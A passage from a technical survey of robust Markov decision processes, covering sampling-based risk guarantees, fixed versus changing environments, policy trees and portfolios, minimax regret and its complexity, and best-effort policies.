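Evaluating the policy in every environment would take too long for the larger lists, so RFPG groups the environments, for each state and action, by the effect of that action. In the grid, moving from the starting cell has the same effect wherever the obstacle is, so there is one group. In a cell that may contain the obstacle, there are two. Once the policy is fixed, the only choice left at each step is nature's choice of group, which gives an MDP. PAYNT then searches for the lowest value that a consistent choice of groups can produce, splitting sets of environments as in the nested search described earlier, and can cover thousands of environments in one computation.

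The six benchmarks have between 81 and about 131,000 environments. The comparison methods could not handle the full sets, so Galesloot and colleagues drew ten environments at random and gave each method an hour. Some comparison methods optimized a policy for each of the ten environments and kept the one with the best worst case. Others merged the ten into a single POMDP that picks one at random, and so optimized the average. These are the results for one such draw on an obstacle problem with about 12,000 environments.

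| Method | Worst value in the ten environments | Worst value in all environments |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a single environment (POMDP solver) | −180 | −284 |
| Gradient ascent on the merged POMDP | −173 | −230 |
| RFPG on the ten environments | −149 | −220 |
| RFPG on all environments | not reported | −206 |

On the three benchmarks with 6,000 or more environments, the best comparison method performed 19 to 36% worse than RFPG on average. On the largest, training in randomly chosen environments instead of the worst ones gave much poorer policies, whose quality fluctuated strongly during training.

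On one of the smaller benchmarks, which has 1,600 environments, RFPG did 23% better on average when given only ten of them than when given all of them. More information should not hurt, so with the full set the search must have stopped at a poor local optimum or run out of time.

RFPG's robust value is still reliable, up to numerical precision, because PAYNT has checked the policy against the complete list. If the value reaches ν, the policy solves the robust problem, with the same certainty as a policy found by complete search. If it doesn't, another policy might still reach ν.

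### A policy that no small change improves

For a single known MDP that can start in any state, gradient ascent on the table of probabilities stops only at optimal policies. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that the same holds for robust problems with very general sets of environments, and a 2025 paper by Kitamura and others made a similar claim. Kitamura and colleagues refuted both claims in 2026 with an example that has only two environments.

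The example has three states: s1, s2 and a costly state. Each visit to the costly state costs 1, γ is 0.9, and the aim is to keep the total cost low. The process starts in s1 or s2 with probability 0.45 each, and in the costly state with probability 0.1. In environment 1, action a leads to s1 from both s1 and s2. Action b keeps the process in s2 but sends it from s1 to the costly state, which leads to s2. Environment 2 is the same with s1 and s2 swapped.

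Always playing a is optimal because the process never returns to the costly state, so the only cost is the unavoidable 0.1 from starting there. Always playing b costs 0.1 + 0.45 · 0.9 = 0.505 in both environments, because a process that starts in the wrong state visits the costly state once.

Now suppose the policy always plays b, and we try to improve it by playing a with probability 0.01 in s1. In environment 1, this slightly delays the visit to the costly state and saves about 0.0004. In environment 2, b keeps the process safely in s1, while a moves it to s2 and then almost certainly through the costly state, which adds about 0.07 to the total cost. Changing the policy in s2 has the opposite effects in the two environments.

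Every small change therefore raises the worst-case cost, although a large one would cut it to a fifth. If the policy plays a with the same probability in s1 and s2, the cost rises to about 1.94 when that probability is one half and falls below 0.505 only when it exceeds about 95%. Kitamura and colleagues prove that subgradient descent with sufficiently small steps η, started from "always b", never moves more than 3η away from that policy.

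The 2025 proof had equated the smallest slope among the worst environments with the smallest slope among their averages. The two can differ at a kink. In the example, the policy could be improved for each environment alone but not for their average, so the method stays where it is.

Subgradient descent does reach the optimum if the process can start in every state and one of two conditions holds for every policy. Either all of the policy's worst environments have the same transition probabilities, or one of them has the highest Q(s, a) for every state and action. The conditions cover (s,a)-rectangular and r-rectangular sets, models in which only the costs are uncertain, and models in which a penalty on the choice of environment makes the worst case unique. Dynamic programming already solves these rectangular cases, and the penalty changes the problem by giving less weight to environments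 far from the estimate. A list of environments usually meets neither condition. Whether the method works for s-rectangular sets is an open question, though Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that it does.

Even where the theorem applies, its bound on the number of steps is too large to be practical. The bound grows with 1/ε⁴ and with 1/(1 − γ)^18, and the second factor alone is 10^18 for γ = 0.9. In practice, people run the method for as long as they can. Restarting it from different policies helps against traps like this one, but no number of restarts can prove that a better policy doesn't exist.

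### Drawing environments at random

When a set of environments is continuous and has links between states, even finding the worst environment for one policy is hard. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that some gradient methods find it but require significant computation. Sampling avoids the need to find the worst environment.

Unlike the robust problem, sampling assumes that the environments come from a probability distribution. In an uncertain parametric MDP, the transition probabilities depend on parameters, such as the strength and direction of the wind around a drone, and each new environment's parameters are drawn from this distribution. The distribution can be unknown, as long as we can sample from it, for instance by flying the drone on different days.

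The risk of a policy is the probability that its value in a newly drawn environment is below ν. Suppose we fix a policy, draw N environments independently, and find that it reaches ν in all of them. If its risk were greater than ε, this would happen with probability less than (1 − ε)^N. We can therefore choose N so that

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

and conclude, with confidence 1 − β, that the risk is at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, N must be at least 90. Lowering ε to 0.01 takes 459 environments, while lowering β to one in a million, with ε still at 0.05, takes only 270. High confidence is cheap, but a low risk is not.

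If the policy misses ν in k of the N environments, the largest risk consistent with this outcome is the ε that solves

Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, with the sum running from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N environments. With one failure allowed, N has to be 130 instead of 90. Neither formula depends on the number of states, the number of parameters or the shape of the distribution.

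### When the same sample shaped the policy

The argument fails if the designer used the same N environments to choose the policy. Suppose each environment is a lock with one of a million equally likely passwords. A policy that tries the 90 sampled passwords in turn opens all 90 sampled locks, but its chance of opening a new lock is less than one in ten thousand.

The scenario approach, a theory from control engineering, corrects for this by counting the samples that mattered. A support sample is one whose removal would change the chosen policy. In the password example, all 90 are support samples, so there is no guarantee. If only a few are, the others are almost as good as fresh tests. A general version of the bound, due to Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, gives the risk with s support samples as at most

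ε = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, s)))^(1/(N−s)).

For N = 200 and β = 10^−5, this is about 0.11 with one support sample, 0.18 with five and 0.36 with twenty.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, use a sharper bound of the same kind. They draw 200 environments, run subgradient ascent on the worst of them, and count every environment that ties for the worst value as a support sample. These are the environments whose value functions meet at the kink, so the two-action example would have two.

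In their hardest benchmark, a drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles. They compare their policy with two alternatives. One merges the samples into an interval MDP, in which each transition probability ranges from its lowest to its highest sampled value. The other, by Badings and others, computes a separate optimal policy for each environment. The table shows the success probability each method guarantees, with the upper bound on the risk in parentheses.

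| Drone benchmark | One policy, subgradient ascent | One policy, interval MDP | Separate policy for each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform | 0.195 (0.245) | 0.065 (1) | 0.301 (0.056) |
| x-neg | 0.102 (0.440) | 0.012 (1) | 0.198 (0.056) |
| y-pos | 0.444 (0.163) | 0.050 (1) | 0.564 (0.056) |

The interval method is pessimistic because it assumes the worst value for every transition at once, as if the wind could push the drone left and right at the same time. Every environment that sets an endpoint of some interval counts as a support sample, so the method's risk bound is 1, which gives no guarantee.

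The guarantee in the last column, which looks best, is for the ∀∃ question. A new environment very probably has a good policy, but the drone can use that policy only if it can identify the environment. When Rickard and colleagues ran these policies without identifying the environment, the policies missed the guaranteed value in 75 to 80% of new environments. The single policy from subgradient ascent missed it in 7 to 10%, well within its bounds. Subgradient ascent took 16 to 26 hours, compared with about four minutes for the interval MDP.

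The bound for subgradient ascent also assumes that the ascent has found the optimal policy for the sample. The method cannot check this, and it may have stopped at a local optimum. Rickard and colleagues left the convergence analysis to later work.

### Environments known only from trials

Testing the policy on a second sample removes this problem, because the first formula then applies to any policy, however poor the search that found it. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, split their sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. They also drop the assumption that the transition probabilities of a sampled environment are known. For example, a drone operator on a windy day doesn't know these probabilities and can only fly and record what happens.

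They use these recorded runs to compute an interval for each transition probability, such that all the intervals for one environment are correct with probability at least 0.9999. Robust value iteration on the intervals then gives a lower bound on the policy's value in that environment. With 300 verification environments, the chance that all the bounds are valid could be as low as 97%, which is too low for an overall confidence of 99%. Their theorem therefore allows for a few invalid bounds and counts those environments as failures. The resulting risk bound is 0.027, compared with 0.015 if the values were known exactly.

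The guarantees were tight. In the drone benchmark, the policy's lowest value in any sampled environment was 0.711, and the method certified 0.710. The policy fell below that value in 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments. In all six benchmarks, this share was at most 0.5%. Users can discard the worst samples to get a higher guaranteed value at a higher risk. Discarding the ten worst of 300 raises the risk bound to 0.075.

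The intervals don't reflect that one wind speed affects many transitions. Pooling data from transitions known to have the same probability narrows the intervals. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, go further and translate the statistical uncertainty into a region of parameter values. This region keeps the links between transitions but makes the model hard to solve, so they enclose it in simpler sets.

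In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) do without a model. They run the finished policy many times in each sampled environment and compute a lower bound on its value from the results. In their example, an agent must take five steps and slips with an unknown probability p at each, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)^5. With 250 sampled values of p and 1,000 runs for each, the risk certified at 99% confidence is close to the true risk. The method does not depend on the number of states, so it also works for robots with continuous states, where no model checker can compute the value.

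### When almost all environments are enough

These methods replace "for all environments" with "for all but a fraction ε of them, with confidence 1 − β". Here ε bounds the share of future environments in which the policy misses its threshold, and β is the chance that this bound is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

The change can make a problem much easier. In the earlier example with thirty switches, testing one policy in every environment took over twelve days. Testing it in 459 random ones takes half a second, and if it passes them all, we can be 99% confident that it fails in at most 1% of the billion environments, though that could still be ten million. Finding a policy can become easier too. In the 3-SAT reduction, where each clause is an environment, randomly chosen truth values satisfy a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. A deterministic policy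 that succeeds in at least 7/8 of the environments therefore exists and is easy to find, but finding one that succeeds in all of them is NP-hard.

The weaker guarantee is enough when environments keep coming from the same source as the sample and an occasional poor one is tolerable. A drone that flies every day with a risk bound of 0.027 may have up to about ten days a year when its chance of success is below the promised level. An operator who can call off a flight may accept that. The guarantee is of little use if the climate changes after the sampling, or if one rare environment would be catastrophic. It also fails when an adversary chooses the environment, because an attacker will look for the rare cases that the sample missed.

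Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, distinguish statistical guarantees such as these from guarantees based on Lipschitz continuity, which use a known limit on how fast a result can change with its inputs. In the earlier three-branch example, the success probability was (x² + (1 − x) + 1/4)/3, which changes by at most 1/3 per unit of x. Testing x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gives a lowest value of 1/3. Every other x is within 0.05 of a tested one, so the success probability is at least 1/3 − 0.05/3, or about 0.317, for all x. This restores the "for all" without assuming a distribution. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and the same spacing gives about 26 billion points for ten parameters.

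## What divides the approaches: fixed environments, several policies and regret

These methods differ largely in the problem they solve. Robust value iteration assumes the environment can change at every step, while a multi-environment MDP keeps it fixed. Nearly all the methods so far look for a single policy, although someone who can identify the environment in time could prepare several. Nearly all of them also evaluate a policy by its worst-case value, which can be low merely because one environment is hard for every policy.

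### A fixed environment or a changing one

An aircraft's geometry stays the same throughout a flight. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses aircraft as an example of a system whose controller has to work for a range of fixed environments. The population a patient belongs to and the position of a rock also stay the same but, as Iyengar observed, traffic on a driver's route changes.

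Treating a fixed environment as a changing one gives a valid guarantee, but it may be far too low. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (2026), give an extreme example with two states and no decisions. The process earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One environment always sends it to state 0, where it starts, and the other always sends it to state 1. With γ = 0.9, the total reward is 10 in the first environment and 9 in the second. If nature can alternate between the two, the process changes state at every step and earns nothing. Grand-Clément also lets nature choose a fixed mixture of the two environments, which lowers the worst total to about 5.

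The opposite mistake, assuming a fixed environment when it can change, is more dangerous because it can make a guarantee false. In the trial-round example, the policy that repeats action a after a success and plays b after a failure succeeds with probability at least 0.68 if the environment is fixed. If nature can switch environments after the trial, it can choose e2, where a rarely works, after a success and e1, where b rarely works, after a failure. The guarantee then drops to 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.21, which is less than the 0.3 guaranteed by ignoring the trial and always playing b. When it is unclear whether the environment is fixed, it is therefore safer to assume that it can change, as long as some policy reaches ν under that assumption.

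The harm a changing environment can do depends on what nature sees before it picks the probabilities for each step. Grand-Clément shows that if nature sees the current state and action, the best guarantee equals that of the best memoryless policy for the (s,a)-rectangular extension of the set. If nature sees the state but not the action, the same holds for the s-rectangular extension. Rectangular methods are therefore exact for these kinds of changing environment, even if the original set links different states. They are too pessimistic only when the environment is fixed. Learning has no value in either kind of changing environment, because what the policy learns may no longer hold at the next step.

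Links between states matter again if nature must choose the whole environment for a step before it sees the state. Weather that affects every road at once and changes from hour to hour is an example. Nature then faces a POMDP, because it learns the state one step late. Memoryless policies may no longer be good enough. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the best memoryless policy guarantees 3/10, while a policy that randomizes differently in the first step than in later ones guarantees 5/16.

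For (s,a)-rectangular sets, whether the environment is fixed or changing does not matter for the best memoryless policies, as Suilen and colleagues also note, but it can matter for a particular policy with memory. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example from constrained MDPs, where a policy must keep a second total, the utility, above a limit and so remembers how much it has collected. The example has one uncertain transition, which occurs only once. The policy's expected utility is 1/2 in every fixed environment because its losses after one history offset its gains after another. If the uncertain probability can lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and nature can choose it based on the amount collected so far, the expected utility drops to 0.3.

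Zouitine and colleagues use the cases in which the two assumptions agree. Their algorithm, IWOCS, keeps a list of fixed environments and solves each one as an ordinary MDP. It rates each action by its lowest optimal value across the list, and its policy picks the highest-rated action in each state. It then searches for the environment that is worst for this policy and adds it to the list. If the policy's value in that environment matches its rating, the policy is robust and the search ends. The method resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, except that each environment on the list has its own optimal policy, so the ratings can be too high. They are reliable only for sets of environments in which the order of the quantifiers does not matter.

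The right assumption depends on how quickly the environment changes compared with the length of a run, which repeated measurements within a run can show. For cases in between, such as a machine that breaks at most once, one can limit how often nature may intervene, as k-rectangular sets do.

### Knowing the environment before the start

If the environment becomes known before the policy has to act, each environment can have its own policy. *Policies Grow on Trees*, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives the example of a delivery robot that has to reach a desk with probability at least 0.99. A chair may stand in various places, and the robot scans the room as it enters. This is the easy ∀∃ question, which can be answered by solving each environment separately. But with millions of environments, this takes too long and produces millions of policies to store and check.

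A policy tree is a compact alternative. Its inner nodes split the set of environments, for instance by the chair's coordinates. Each leaf either gives one policy that reaches the threshold in all its environments or records that no policy reaches it in any of them. In the example, the robot goes around by the bottom right corner if the chair is in the upper left, and along the left wall if the chair is on the right. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy reaches 0.99.

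The algorithm applies the two tests described earlier, first to the full set of environments. If the robot reaches the threshold against an opponent who may switch environments at every step, the set becomes a leaf labelled with the robot's policy. If the robot misses the threshold even when it picks the environments itself, the set becomes a leaf with the negative verdict. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the set in two and repeats the tests on each part.

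In the two-action example with a threshold of 0.85, the game has value 0.3, and the version in which the decision-maker also picks the environment has value 0.9. The threshold lies between these values, so the algorithm separates e1 from e2. Action a has value 0.9 in e1, so that leaf contains a policy. The best value in e2 is 0.8, so the other leaf is marked as having no policy that meets the threshold.

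The procedure always ends, because the opponent has no choice in a set with one environment. How soon it ends depends on how the algorithm splits the sets. If the opponent used different environments in two states, the algorithm can put those environments in different parts so the opponent can no longer switch between them. It can instead split by the environments the robot picks in the second test, which tends to separate solvable environments from unsolvable ones. Splitting this way was about 15 times faster on a rover problem in which fewer than half of the environments were solvable, but it ran out of time on three problems in which all or nearly all were solvable.

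A final step merges policies that agree in every state that both can reach. For the rover problem, it reduced about 38,000 policies to 69. For a drone problem with about 4,000 environments, it reduced 234 policies to one.

On a problem with 94 million environments, the algorithm took 24 minutes to find 246 policies that together cover all of them. Solving the environments one by one covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours. On an obstacle problem with about 400 million environments, the algorithm took less than five minutes, compared with an estimated three to four days one by one. It did worse on Rocks-6-4, where one policy would work for all of the roughly 7,000 environments. Because the opponent can switch environments, the tree had 2,238 policies and took about five times as long as solving the environments separately.

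In a policy tree, the splitting determines the number of policies. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, fix the number k in advance. Their examples are a rescue team that learns the layout of a disaster area shortly before its mission but cannot train for every possible layout, and a hospital that has to validate every treatment protocol. They seek k memoryless deterministic policies that minimize the largest regret across environments. The regret in an environment is the gap between the best value attainable there and the value of the best of the k policies. The problem is NP-hard even for k = 1, by another reduction from 3-SAT with one environment per clause.

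Their algorithm, KAPS, uses an outer search to divide the environments into k groups and an inner search to find the best policy for each group. The outer search can discard a division early because adding an environment to a group never lowers the group's regret. The inner search computes its bounds by letting each environment use its own best policy among those still allowed, much as the exact methods for several models do.

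With a single policy and a five-minute limit, KAPS proved its answer optimal on nine of 13 problems, while a mixed-integer program did so on three. On every benchmark, adding the second policy reduced regret the most. On a four-by-four grid of ice with seven possible arrangements of holes, the best single policy had a worst-case regret of 1.00, and using two policies reduced it to zero.

Lutz and colleagues exclude policies with memory because such a policy could infer the environment from what has happened and then behave differently in each one, so it would in effect be several policies. Whether one policy is enough therefore depends on what counts as one policy, and a regulator who has to approve each rule will count differently from an engineer who only has to store a program.

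### Finding out the environment afterwards

Sometimes we can learn about the environment only while the system is operating, but the same system runs many times. For this case, *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* proposes preparing a small portfolio of memoryless policies in advance and selecting among them as evidence comes in.

Its example is an actuator that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The operator can choose one of nine calibrations, c = 0, 1/8, 2/8, …, 1, and the task succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². With the single calibration 1/2, the worst cases are p = 0 and p = 1, where the task succeeds with probability 3/4. The ideal calibration always succeeds, so the worst regret is 1/4. With the three calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1, the nearest one is at most 1/4 away, and the worst regret is 1/16. With the five calibrations 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4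 and 1, the nearest one is at most 1/8 away, and the worst regret is 1/64. Halving the distance between calibrations cuts the worst regret to a quarter.

These figures assume that the operator already uses the best policy in the portfolio. The paper finds that policy with the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, which tries the policies repeatedly and more often chooses those that could still turn out best, given the results so far. A larger portfolio has less regret, but finding its best policy takes longer.

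The paper's experiments measure both effects. The program divides the ranges of two uncertain parameters into 100 cells, computes the best policy for the middle of each cell, and uses clustering to pick a few representative policies. For the climate control of a data center, where the total reward can reach 2,080, the worst regret was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. The true worst regret may be higher, because the program measured it on only 1,000 randomly drawn environments. With ten policies, UCB had identified the best one in about half of the runs after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each, and the policy it recommended by then was almost as good as the best.

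A data center can run that many trials. For a single run, a policy that uses memory to learn during the run is the better model, though it is harder to compute and check.

### Regret instead of the worst-case value

The robust regret of a policy π is its regret in the environment where that is largest:

max over e of [ V*(e) − V(π, e) ],

where V*(e) is the best value that any policy attains in e. Suppose a disease has a severe form and an ordinary form, and a doctor who cannot tell them apart must choose between two drugs.

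| Drug | Cure, severe form | Cure, ordinary form | Robust value | Robust regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Drug B has the better robust value, because its worst case is better by 0.02. In the ordinary form, however, its cure rate is 0.40, compared with 0.90 for drug A, so drug A has the lower robust regret. The severe form alone determines the robust value, even though neither drug does much against it and it therefore gives little reason to choose one over the other.

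Regret has its own weakness because it depends on the alternatives. If we add a drug C that cures the severe form with probability 0.70 and the ordinary form with probability 0.05, the regret in the severe form becomes 0.60 for A and 0.58 for B. Nobody would choose C, since its regret in the ordinary form is 0.85, but adding it changes the best choice by regret from A to B. The robust values of A and B do not change.

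Low regret also doesn't guarantee an acceptable result. Drug A has very little regret but fails nine out of ten patients with the severe form. The robust value is therefore the right measure if a fixed standard exists, such as the delivery robot's 0.99, and every environment has a policy that meets it. Regret makes more sense when some environments have no good policy or when people will compare the outcome with what was possible.

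For a list of environments, the two measures lead to nearly the same computation. A program finds V*(e) for each environment by solving an ordinary MDP. A policy has robust regret at most r exactly if V(π, e) ≥ V*(e) − r for every e, which is the robust problem with a separate threshold for each environment. For drug A and r = 0.02, the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.88. Using separate thresholds is the only change needed in mixed-integer programs and counterexample-guided search. A designer can require both a minimum value and a maximum regret by using the higher of the two thresholds in each environment.

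### Why regret is hard even with independent uncertainty

Regret is hardest to compute for rectangular sets, where the robust value is easy to compute. To maximize regret, nature must make the given policy do badly and the best policy do well, and both policies' values may depend on the same uncertain step.

An example from *Adaptive Policy Portfolios* has a single uncertain step, which fails with probability x and otherwise leads to a prize of 2, with γ = 1/2. After a failure, one policy gives up and another returns to the start and tries again. Giving up has value 1 − x, and trying again has value (1 − x)/(1 − x/4). The regret of giving up is the difference,

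x(1 − x)/(4 − x).

The regret of giving up is zero at x = 0, where nothing fails, and at x = 1, where nothing succeeds. In between it is positive, with a maximum of about 0.072 at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54. Checking the corners of a rectangular set is enough to find the robust value, but not the maximum regret. Here the corners alone would give zero regret for giving up, because the worst case is at an irrational x between them.

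Several uncertain steps make the problem combinatorial. In the paper's proof, each variable of a logical formula appears in several places, and rectangularity lets nature set each copy separately. One policy does well if the copies make every clause true, while the other's performance depends on whether the copies of each variable agree. The gap between the two policies is largest exactly when the copies agree and satisfy the formula, so comparing the policies links states that rectangularity treats as independent. Checking the regret of one given policy is therefore coNP-hard, whereas a linear program computes its robust value in polynomial time.

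The problem is harder for a portfolio, whose regret is large only in an environment where all its members do badly. Each member can test a different condition on the same uncertain probabilities, so such an environment must satisfy all the conditions at once. These conditions can encode a system of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, and certifying a portfolio is ∀ℝ-complete even under rectangularity.

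| Task | Polytope with links between states | (s,a)-rectangular polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Check the regret of one policy | ∀ℝ-complete | coNP-hard, in ∀ℝ |
| Check the regret of a portfolio | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Find one randomized policy | ∀ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |
| Find at most k randomized policies | ∃∀ℝ-complete | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |

In the bottom row, k is encoded in unary. The proof of ∃∀ℝ-completeness links choices in different states, so it does not apply to rectangular sets, whose exact complexity class remains open.

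These results seem to conflict with earlier work. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) gives a Bellman equation for regret and reports that dynamic programming with it minimizes the worst-case regret exactly if the uncertainties are independent. The earlier and later results can both hold for (s,a)-rectangular sets only if that method sometimes takes more than polynomial time, or if P = NP. For linked uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues plan over several steps at a time, which takes more computing time but gives better policies.

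### Choosing among equally robust policies

Several policies often have the same worst-case value, so a designer who optimizes for that value may still have to choose among them. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment of the set and better in at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it.

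In their example, action a₁ leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and action a₂ with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0 and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so all policies have robust value 0. But a₂ is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always playing a₂ earns about 6.2 in total and always playing a₁ earns 4.5. Only the policy that always plays a₂ is best-effort.

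Abate and colleagues prove that a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case always exists for s-rectangular sets. To find one, their algorithm first runs robust value iteration and keeps only the actions that are optimal in the worst case. Using only these actions, it then looks for the best policies under the most favourable probabilities. If a single policy remains, it is best-effort. Otherwise, the algorithm compares how fast the values rise as the probabilities move away from the worst case.

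They tested this on a grid where a robot can move in each direction in two ways. One has a fixed probability of slipping, and the other has a probability that may be lower but is never higher. Both have the same worst case. The model checker PRISM tended to take whichever action the model listed first, so it picked the better action in only about a fifth of the states when the model listed that action last. Adding the second computation led to the better action in every state. It less than doubled the running time, and for 10,000 states it added five or six seconds to about 50.

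The method only breaks ties between policies that are optimal in the worst case. With the two drugs, it would still choose B, whose worst case is better by 0.02. Abate and colleagues name policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case as a next step. The method also needs s-rectangularity. If that assumption has enlarged the set of environments, a policy may be undominated only because of an environment that the modeller never thought possible.
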